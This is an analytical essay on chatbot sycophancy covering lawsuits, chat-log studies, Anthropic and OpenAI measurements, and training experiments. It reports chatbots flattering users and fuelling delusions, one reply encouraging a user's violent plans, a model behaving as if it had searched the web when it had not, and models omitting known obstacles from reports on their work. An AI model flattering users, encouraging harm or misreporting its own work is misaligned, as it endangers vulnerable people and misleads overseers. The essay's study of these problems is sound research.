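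Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. Sycophancy alone can't prove that motive, because rewarding a model for approval will produce flattery whether or not anyone at the company wants dependent users.

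In a similar case against another company, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her case proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbots, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). The company agreed to settle in January 2026, and a settlement produces no finding about what caused the death.

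The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm done by sycophancy because some of them concern other failures. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Later plaintiffs allege that public-relations executives overrode the safety team's advice to report the account, which OpenAI disputes, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If OpenAI did fail to report a threat, that failure did not depend on whether the chatbot had encouraged the shooter. The coordinated cases also differ from one another. Press summaries describe the first 12 as wrongful-death suits, but five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' own motion involve a death, as quoted in The Volokh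 Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Other allegations are directly about agreement. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit involving a North Carolina woman who believed that her husband mistreated her and meant to leave her penniless in a divorce. The suit calls these beliefs delusions and alleges that ChatGPT fuelled them, then helped her plan his murder. As in the quarrel over the late partner, the chatbot had only one side's account, in this case the wife's.

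### Nineteen people's chat logs

Complete chat logs are better evidence than court filings, which quote the passages that help one side. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected complete logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. Most of the conversations in the later *DelusionEval* test probably come from the same collection.

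The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a user or a chatbot might do in a message, and had a Gemini model apply them. Six of the codes count as sycophancy. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one person that their idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The overall rate of sycophancy is less informative. Moore and colleagues put it at more than 80% of chatbot messages in their text but more than 70% in a chart, perhaps because the chart averages over participants. Both figures include replies that only summarise what the user wrote to show understanding, as therapists deliberately do. These made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. In *ELEPHANT*, models validated users in 72% of replies to ordinary requests for advice, so these 19 people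 may have received similar treatment to other users.

The chatbots' responses to people in crisis are more alarming.

| What the user expressed | Messages | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Thoughts of violence against others | 82 | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

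The columns overlap because a chatbot can do more than one of these things. The paper's introduction and chart both give a third as the figure for encouragement of violence, but one sentence gives 17%, which is probably the figure for discouragement, used there by mistake.

One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. That reply was indefensible whatever his state beforehand. The logs are strongest as evidence of the chatbot's conduct, because readers can judge it without knowing what it led to.

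Percentages from the logs need more caution. Two researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They didn't read all the unflagged messages, so nobody knows how many violent thoughts Gemini missed, and users often express such thoughts in euphemisms. The 82 messages also came from at most 19 people, and one person in a long crisis could account for many of them.

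Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They suggest that such messages may be leading to excessive use. The pattern could also arise because a user who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely both to bring up romance and to keep talking.

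### The chatbot's part and the user's

It is much harder to determine whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions than whether it behaved badly. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. By his own account, he was already ill during those conversations. To determine how much worse ChatGPT made him, we would need to know how he would have fared that year without it.

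The same difficulty arises where nobody reports an earlier illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after long philosophical exchanges with ChatGPT. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that these had led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Someone reading the full log could see who introduced the idea and who kept returning to it, but not what Mathias would have concluded from reading the same philosophers without ChatGPT.

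An agreeable chatbot could mislead even a healthy person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models how, with a user who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot provides. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a man gives his new theory of physics a 10% chance of being right. Each reply brings a finding that he takes to be twice as likely if the theory is true than if it is false. His odds start at 1 to 9 and double each time, so he is 78% confident after five replies and 99% confident after ten. If the chatbot was making up or selecting findings to please him, they were worthless as evidence and he should still be at 10%, though his only mistake was to trust the chatbot. This shows that a delusional spiral doesn't require illness, but not how many of the real ones happened this way.

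The reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm either. The same paper notes that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots, that would be 100,000 people among 500 million users, and many of them would be talking to ChatGPT as they fell ill. The reports could all be such coincidences. They could also be a small fraction of the real harm, since most families will never have heard of the organisation. Medical records depend less on who comes forward. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that count depends on the psychiatrists having asked about chatbots and written down the answers.

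The failed update offers a better way to separate the model's contribution to harm from the user's. OpenAI changed the model for hundreds of millions of people and restored the old version about four days later. Most of them had the same illnesses, marriages and jobs on 26 April as they had a week earlier. If the same users became angrier or announced more rash decisions over that weekend, and these changes reversed once the old model returned, the update would be the most likely cause. OpenAI has the conversations needed to check this. Four days is too short to study a delusion that takes months to develop, but long enough to measure the anger and impulsiveness that OpenAI described.

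## Measurements of real conversations

A company that stores its users' conversations can count how often its chatbot flatters them, without using scripts or simulated users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports this count for people who asked Claude what to do about their health, work, money and relationships. OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for GPT-5 and, more recently, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release.

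### 37,657 requests for guidance

Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then kept the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, for example "Should I…?", and dropped requests for facts or general opinions. That left 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the 639,000. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

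Because of the first filter, someone who complains to Claude about her partner every evening for a month presumably counts once, the same as someone who asked one question. If heavy users get more sycophantic replies, as the tests with stored memory suggest they might, the study understates how common such replies are.

Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when asked to.

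These percentages imply about 1,130 sycophantic conversations about relationships, a third of the roughly 3,400 in the whole study. The combined rate for all other topics was about 7%. Anthropic concentrated its training on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations, even though spirituality had a higher rate.

Choosing a target by volume gives no extra weight to serious cases. People also asked Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. One sycophantic answer about a dose could do more harm than a hundred such answers about a text message. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for these high-stakes subjects.

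With about 4,500 conversations on relationships, the sampling error on the 25% is about 1.3 points either way, so the grader's mistakes matter much more. If the grader were as accurate as the hypothetical judge in the earlier example of correcting for judge error, the true rates would be about 5% overall and 27% for relationships, and the difference between topics would be larger than the measured rates suggest.

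But a grader can also make different mistakes on different topics, and I trust the 38% rate for spirituality least of the three. When someone asks which prayer would suit her grief, there may be nothing for Claude to push back on, and a grader that checks for willingness to push back could mislabel ordinary respect as flattery. The Meta grader described earlier has a separate label for religious and value-based claims, which would help here.

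For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff verified only a small subset of the grades, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. People who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button aren't typical users, so the grader may be more or less accurate on other users' conversations.

### Pushback explains little of the gap

To find out why Claude was sycophantic so often in relationship conversations, Anthropic looked at how often people pushed back. People objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks it is harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side.

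That may be right, but the difference in how often people push back is far too small to explain the result. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, a topic with 21% pushback would have a sycophancy rate of 10.9% (0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9), and a topic with 15% would have a rate of 10.4%. This accounts for half a point of an 18-point gap. Either pushback raises Claude's sycophancy much more in conversations about relationships, or most of the gap has another cause. One-sided accounts are the obvious candidate, since people complaining about a partner nearly always give only their own version, while a question about a pension usually has no other side.

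(Both of the calculated rates are also higher than the published overall rate of 9%, and rounding can't account for all of the difference. The 15% may be a simple average over topics of very different sizes, in which case pushback was probably rarer overall than it suggests.)

The way sycophancy is measured partly explains why the rate doubles under pushback. One of the grader's criteria is whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if somebody challenges it. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more chances to be sycophantic. Some users may have objected because Claude was already flattering them. Grading the replies before and after the first objection separately would show how much Claude's behavior changed at that point.

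### Synthetic quarrels and a ship already moving

Anthropic built synthetic relationship scenarios for training from the ways people pushed back on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The reward was therefore based on written principles instead of a user's approval, though it still depended on how a Claude model interpreted those principles.

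Anthropic then tested two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. The test used prefilling, so each new model read the earlier replies as its own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so prefilling makes it harder for the new models to stop the sycophancy.

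On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, were also less sycophantic across guidance topics. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and an older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another person asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

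The halved rate applies only to the stress test, so the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations did not necessarily fall to 12.5%. As in *DelusionEval*, choosing conversations that older models handled badly also favours new ones. If two models were each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but mostly in different ones, a test built from the first model's failures would make the second look far better despite their equal rates. Anthropic drew on failures by several earlier models, so the bias is probably smaller than in this example. Grading a new random sample of Opus 4.7's conversations in the same way as the original 37,657 would show whether sycophancy had fallen in ordinary use.

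Anthropic says it can't tell whether the synthetic data caused the improvement, because many things change between one generation of models and the next, and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without that data. The improvement on topics other than relationships fits two explanations equally well. Claude may have learned something general from the synthetic quarrels, or another change in training may have reduced sycophancy on all topics.

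### GPT-5 on a fixed test and in use

Anthropic measured ordinary use before its training change and a stress test after it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5, compares the same two models on fixed prompts and in production. The models are gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, and the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version. After withdrawing that version, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses to production-like conversations and using the score as a reward.

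| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Prevalence among free users | Not given | Not given | −69% |
| Prevalence among paid users | Not given | Not given | −75% |

The slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040 on the fixed prompts. These resembled real messages, but OpenAI chose ones that could draw out a bad response. The production figures come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

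The results on fixed prompts matched the direction and rough size of the change in production, which is encouraging for anyone who has to decide on a release before real users have tried the model. The slightly larger fall in production could be due to a different mix of conversations, or to benefits that build up over a conversation, which a test on fixed messages can't measure.

However, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy scores. If a similar grader produced the published results, both measurements may partly show that the model had learned to get low scores from the grader.

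The production figures also don't include the absolute rate. A 69% fall could mean that sycophancy dropped from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%, and the difference matters with hundreds of millions of users. The relative fall is easier to trust, because if the grader made errors at the same rates on both models, the true fall was at least as large as the measured one.

### Replaying old chats with a new model

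OpenAI has since started estimating absolute rates before a release. It piloted the method in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests it.

While people were still using GPT-5.2, the researchers forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. They picked recent user messages at random, cut each conversation off after that message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Automated graders counted the replies that showed misbehaviour, and the share of such replies was the forecast. After the release, the same graders assessed GPT-5.4's real conversations, which let the researchers measure the forecast's error. Unlike the conversations in Anthropic's stress test, these are a random sample, so the result estimates how often misbehaviour occurs. The models are also much less likely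 to recognise these conversations as a test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

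For GPT-5.4, though, the method had no overall advantage over assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that the method would do better, but the data didn't support this (p = 0.66). The method did particularly badly on emotional reliance (replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot), one of the tracked behaviours closest to sycophancy.

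| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Bad responses on mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

In all four rows, the old model's rate was a better guide than the forecast. The forecast for emotional reliance was a slight improvement, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

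Forecasts can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Any difference between the replayed replies and the real ones had to come from the simulation. These differences were the main source of the largest errors. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

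The researchers suspect the trouble came from generating replies with different software from the software that serves users. OpenAI has since fixed this, and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error from the simulation itself is down to a factor of 1.2. But the same improvements changed the measurement, so OpenAI could not fairly test the method by comparing the previous card's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

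OpenAI names other limits of the method. It can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may not resemble new ones after a product change, world event or change of season. The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation.

Sycophancy should be common enough to appear in a fairly small sample, but replaying only a single reply might be a problem. If a new model builds on its own flattery, a replay will capture only the first step, a drawback it shares with *DelusionEval*. The forecast will tend to fall between the old model's rate and the new model's true rate, and so underestimate a sudden deterioration like the GPT-4o update. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but in Nogueira and colleagues' five-turn debates, much of the agreement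 appeared only after the first reply.

OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a deployed model. It could naturally be used to replay ordinary chats and grade the replies for sycophancy. Even a rough forecast would have given the company evidence to weigh against the good A/B results in April 2025.

### What the latest system cards measure

The GPT-5 system card had a section on sycophancy, but the seven-point safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the seven headline points of the card that followed in November. They cover matters such as cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not sycophancy.

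The GPT-6 Astra card does report tests of long, adaptive personal conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, report the same kind of test.

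A chatbot can score well on emotional reliance and still be sycophantic. For example, it could discourage dependence by urging the woman whose partner came home late to talk to her friends, but in the same reply tell her that he plainly doesn't respect her.

One of the November findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles sycophancy because the user receives a more pleasing report than the facts justify, as when a reply omits unwelcome feedback. But the omission concerns the model's own performance, and it can happen when the user has expressed no view.

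*Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. If every system card gave the rate of sycophancy in real conversations, outsiders could judge whether this was working. Anthropic has begun to monitor in its system cards whether Claude is honest and preserves users' autonomy, principles it considers more nuanced than avoiding sycophancy.

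### Nine per cent of what?

Even if every developer published a sycophancy rate, the rates would not be comparable unless the developers counted the same thing. Anthropic's figures, for example, can give very different percentages depending on the denominator.

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic conversations among those about relationships | 25% |
| Sycophantic conversations among all requests for guidance | 9% |
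| Sycophantic guidance conversations among all conversations | 0.5% |
| Sycophantic guidance replies among all replies, if every conversation has ten replies and each sycophantic one has a single bad reply | 0.05% |

The last two rows leave out any sycophancy in the other 94% of conversations, and the figure of ten replies is an assumption. Still, one company could report 25% and another 0.05% for chatbots that behave identically. OpenAI's forecasts count replies, and Anthropic's study counts conversations.

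Changes of method also make a single company's figures hard to compare over time. GPT-5.4 produced 63.4 replies per 100,000 that broke OpenAI's harassment policy, and OpenAI forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 86% drop is not a reliable measure of improvement, because OpenAI changed its simulation in the meantime, and it cautions that its policies, graders and data also change over time. In the same card, OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 in one simulation, which predicts about the same amount of disallowed content from both.

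Outsiders could compare developers more fairly by replaying the same conversations with every company's models and using one grader, with some hand-labelled replies from each model. Williams and colleagues tried this kind of replay on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly ranked two models 63.9% of the time, which is a modest success rate.

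It might work better for sycophancy, which is much more common than the behaviours in OpenAI's list. If requests for guidance were as common in WildChat as among Claude's users, 100,000 conversations would contain about 5,900 of them, enough to estimate a sycophancy rate of 9% to within about 0.7 percentage points. But the conversations are old, and people who have agreed to publication may avoid discussing their quarrels.

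### What a transcript leaves out

A grader who reads the woman's conversation about her partner knows no more about that evening than Claude did. If Claude tells her that he was in the wrong, the grader can fault it for being too sure given the evidence it had, but not for being mistaken. In some of the 1,130 sycophantic conversations about relationships, the partner really will have behaved badly. The 25% therefore measures unjustified confidence and undue praise, not how often Claude gave someone a false picture of their relationship.

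The transcript also ends before she does anything. She might apologise, leave him or forget the whole exchange. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to adopt guidance from AI, whether the stakes are low or high, so sycophantic advice probably has consequences fairly often. A chatbot's flattery does more damage if she would otherwise have asked a blunt sister than if she would have asked an equally flattering friend. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The others may have had nobody, or may just not have mentioned it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. This would help show what they did next and whom they would otherwise have asked, although people can only guess what they would have done without Claude.

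Williams and colleagues could use only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for the problems they least want a company to have on record. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel may attach screenshots of the messages, so the excluded conversations probably include many in which the chatbot could see what the other person had written. The study also covered only OpenAI's Thinking models. OpenAI describes GPT-5 Instant as ChatGPT's default in the autumn of 2025, and a person in the middle of an argument is unlikely to switch models first.

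The effect of these gaps depends on how much the rate of sycophancy differs in the missing conversations. Suppose a company can analyse 80% of its requests for guidance and finds sycophancy in 9% of them. If the rate in the missing 20% is also 9%, the overall rate is 9%, but if it is 25%, the overall rate is 12.2%. A larger sample of the conversations the company can see would not help it determine which is right. The company could ask a random group of users for permission to grade all their chats, including temporary ones, and compare the rates, though the users who agreed might not be typical.

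## Training experiments on where sycophancy comes from

Grading a finished chatbot's conversations can show how often it is sycophantic, but not which part of its training caused the sycophancy. Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed preference training, which rewards replies that people like.

Outsiders can now test where sycophancy comes from. A few developers release checkpoints, which are copies of their model saved after each stage of training, along with most of the training data. Researchers can also train copies of a model themselves and change one part of the training at a time.

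### What people and reward models preferred in 2023

Sharma and colleagues supplied the first substantial evidence. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

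They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, comparing its scores for replies that endorsed the misconception and replies that corrected it. When the correction was a bare statement, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

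The 95% figure isn't good evidence that the reward model favors flattery. The bare corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another of Anthropic's reward models. A reward model that responded only to detail and polish would have made the same choices. The 45% figure is more worrying because both replies gave reasons.

Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so when they preferred false replies, it was probably because the replies were convincing rather than flattering.

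Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 gave more sycophantic feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes more often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that later papers mostly repeated the claim that human preferences contribute to sycophancy, without testing it further.

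### Preferring agreement when the user is wrong

People who prefer agreeable replies may be rewarding models for agreeing with users who are right. To check this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their claim-by-claim grader to three datasets of human choices between replies. They scored how agreeable each reply was and compared the preferred reply with the rejected one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
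|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference was harmless. On valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

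Their results are less reassuring for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the claims most like "he plainly doesn't respect me". The gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like a product's own feedback buttons. In Chatbot Arena the gap was larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while in HH-RLHF it was smaller when the stakes were high (2.9) than when they were low (12.5).

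The 23.4-point gap is an imprecise estimate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Even then, the true gap would very probably be positive.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, which may explain the difference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes the message also judges the replies. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it, whereas an independent rater may not share the misconception. The three datasets fit this conjecture but can't confirm it, because they also differ in their models, subjects and instructions.

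### How training can magnify a weak preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these choices, so they didn't test whether a gap of 10.6 points is large enough to matter. The standard mathematics of preference training gives some idea of what such training could do.

Reward models usually assume that the odds of a person choosing one reply over another are *e* raised to the difference between the replies' rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable reply won in 35.5% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable, so those comparisons don't help estimate the value of agreeing. The implied difference in reward, δ, is ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35.

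Training then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty β for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If every agreeing reply earns δ more than every other reply, then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

A model that agrees 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With β = 1, training multiplies these by 1.43, which gives a rate of about 14%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 35, and the rate becomes 79%. The same calculation for all three datasets, again starting from 10%, gives:

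| Dataset | δ | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 0.2 | Rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.35 | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.36 | 14% | 40% | 80% |
| Community Alignment | 0.10 | 11% | 15% | 23% |

How strongly the developer optimises therefore matters as much as how strongly people prefer agreement, and the starting rate matters too. A model that started out agreeing only 0.1% of the time would reach about 3% under the conditions that take the first model to 79%.

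Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. The more agreeable replies may have won partly because they were better written. If so, agreement itself is worth less than 0.35. A good reward model would also reward agreement with valid claims more than agreement with invalid ones. Training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution. Because developers scale their rewards differently, a β of 0.1 may be a much weaker penalty in one system than in another.

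The assumption that all agreeing replies earn the same reward is also unrealistic. Shapira and colleagues drop it and show that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among agreeing replies than among the rest. (Here β is the strength of the penalty. They use β for its inverse, the strength of optimisation.) When the penalty is small, this average depends mostly on the few highest-scoring replies, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if the typical agreeing reply scores badly.

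Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

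A single reward model can therefore push both toward and away from sycophancy, and its overall effect depends on the mix of questions. That would account for the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. It also means that finding a bias in a reward model isn't enough to predict whether training will make a chatbot more sycophantic.

### Three open models at every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, published in November 2026, measured sycophancy in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran three tests on every released checkpoint: *SycEval*'s objections to right answers, the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, and *ELEPHANT*. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

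| Test | Model | Pre-training only | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* (right answers abandoned) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion questions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
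| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score or left it unchanged in the other five, and the average change across all nine was 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

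The 92% figure makes the contribution of later stages look too small, at least on opinions. Chance alone gives about 50%, so the comparison should use points above chance. After SFT, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above chance, which is 83% of the 42.0 points it reached after preference training. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above chance after SFT and 43.5 in its final form, so SFT accounts for 68% of the final excess.

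Most of OLMo 3's later increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Nobody has explained why. The developers released the questions and rewards from this stage but not the model's replies, so the researchers couldn't examine what it had learned from. At the same stage, Tülu 3's score on opinions rose by only 1.5 points.

The averages for *ELEPHANT* also hide large changes. When OLMo 3 replied to Reddit posters whom commenters had condemned, preference training made it validate them more often (74.0% to 87.6%) and avoid clear guidance more often (65.8% to 83.9%), but accept their framing less often (87.7% to 70.5%). Validation scores can reflect ordinary warmth, so it isn't clear whether the model got better or worse.

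The scores for models with pre-training only are the least reliable because many of the replies were incoherent. On *ELEPHANT*, the researchers discarded between 52% and 85% of these models' replies. Part of the jump at SFT also comes from the model learning to reply like an assistant. SmolLM3 gives a better comparison because it had an extra training stage on reasoning before SFT. The share of right answers it abandoned rose from 24.5% after that stage to 53.4% after SFT.

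### Sycophantic arithmetic problems

To find out which data might be responsible, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity on 450 of the opinion questions, both when it gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other one. The average difference between the two is a direction in the model's activity that should correspond to agreeing. They then measured how strongly examples from each training dataset activated that direction.

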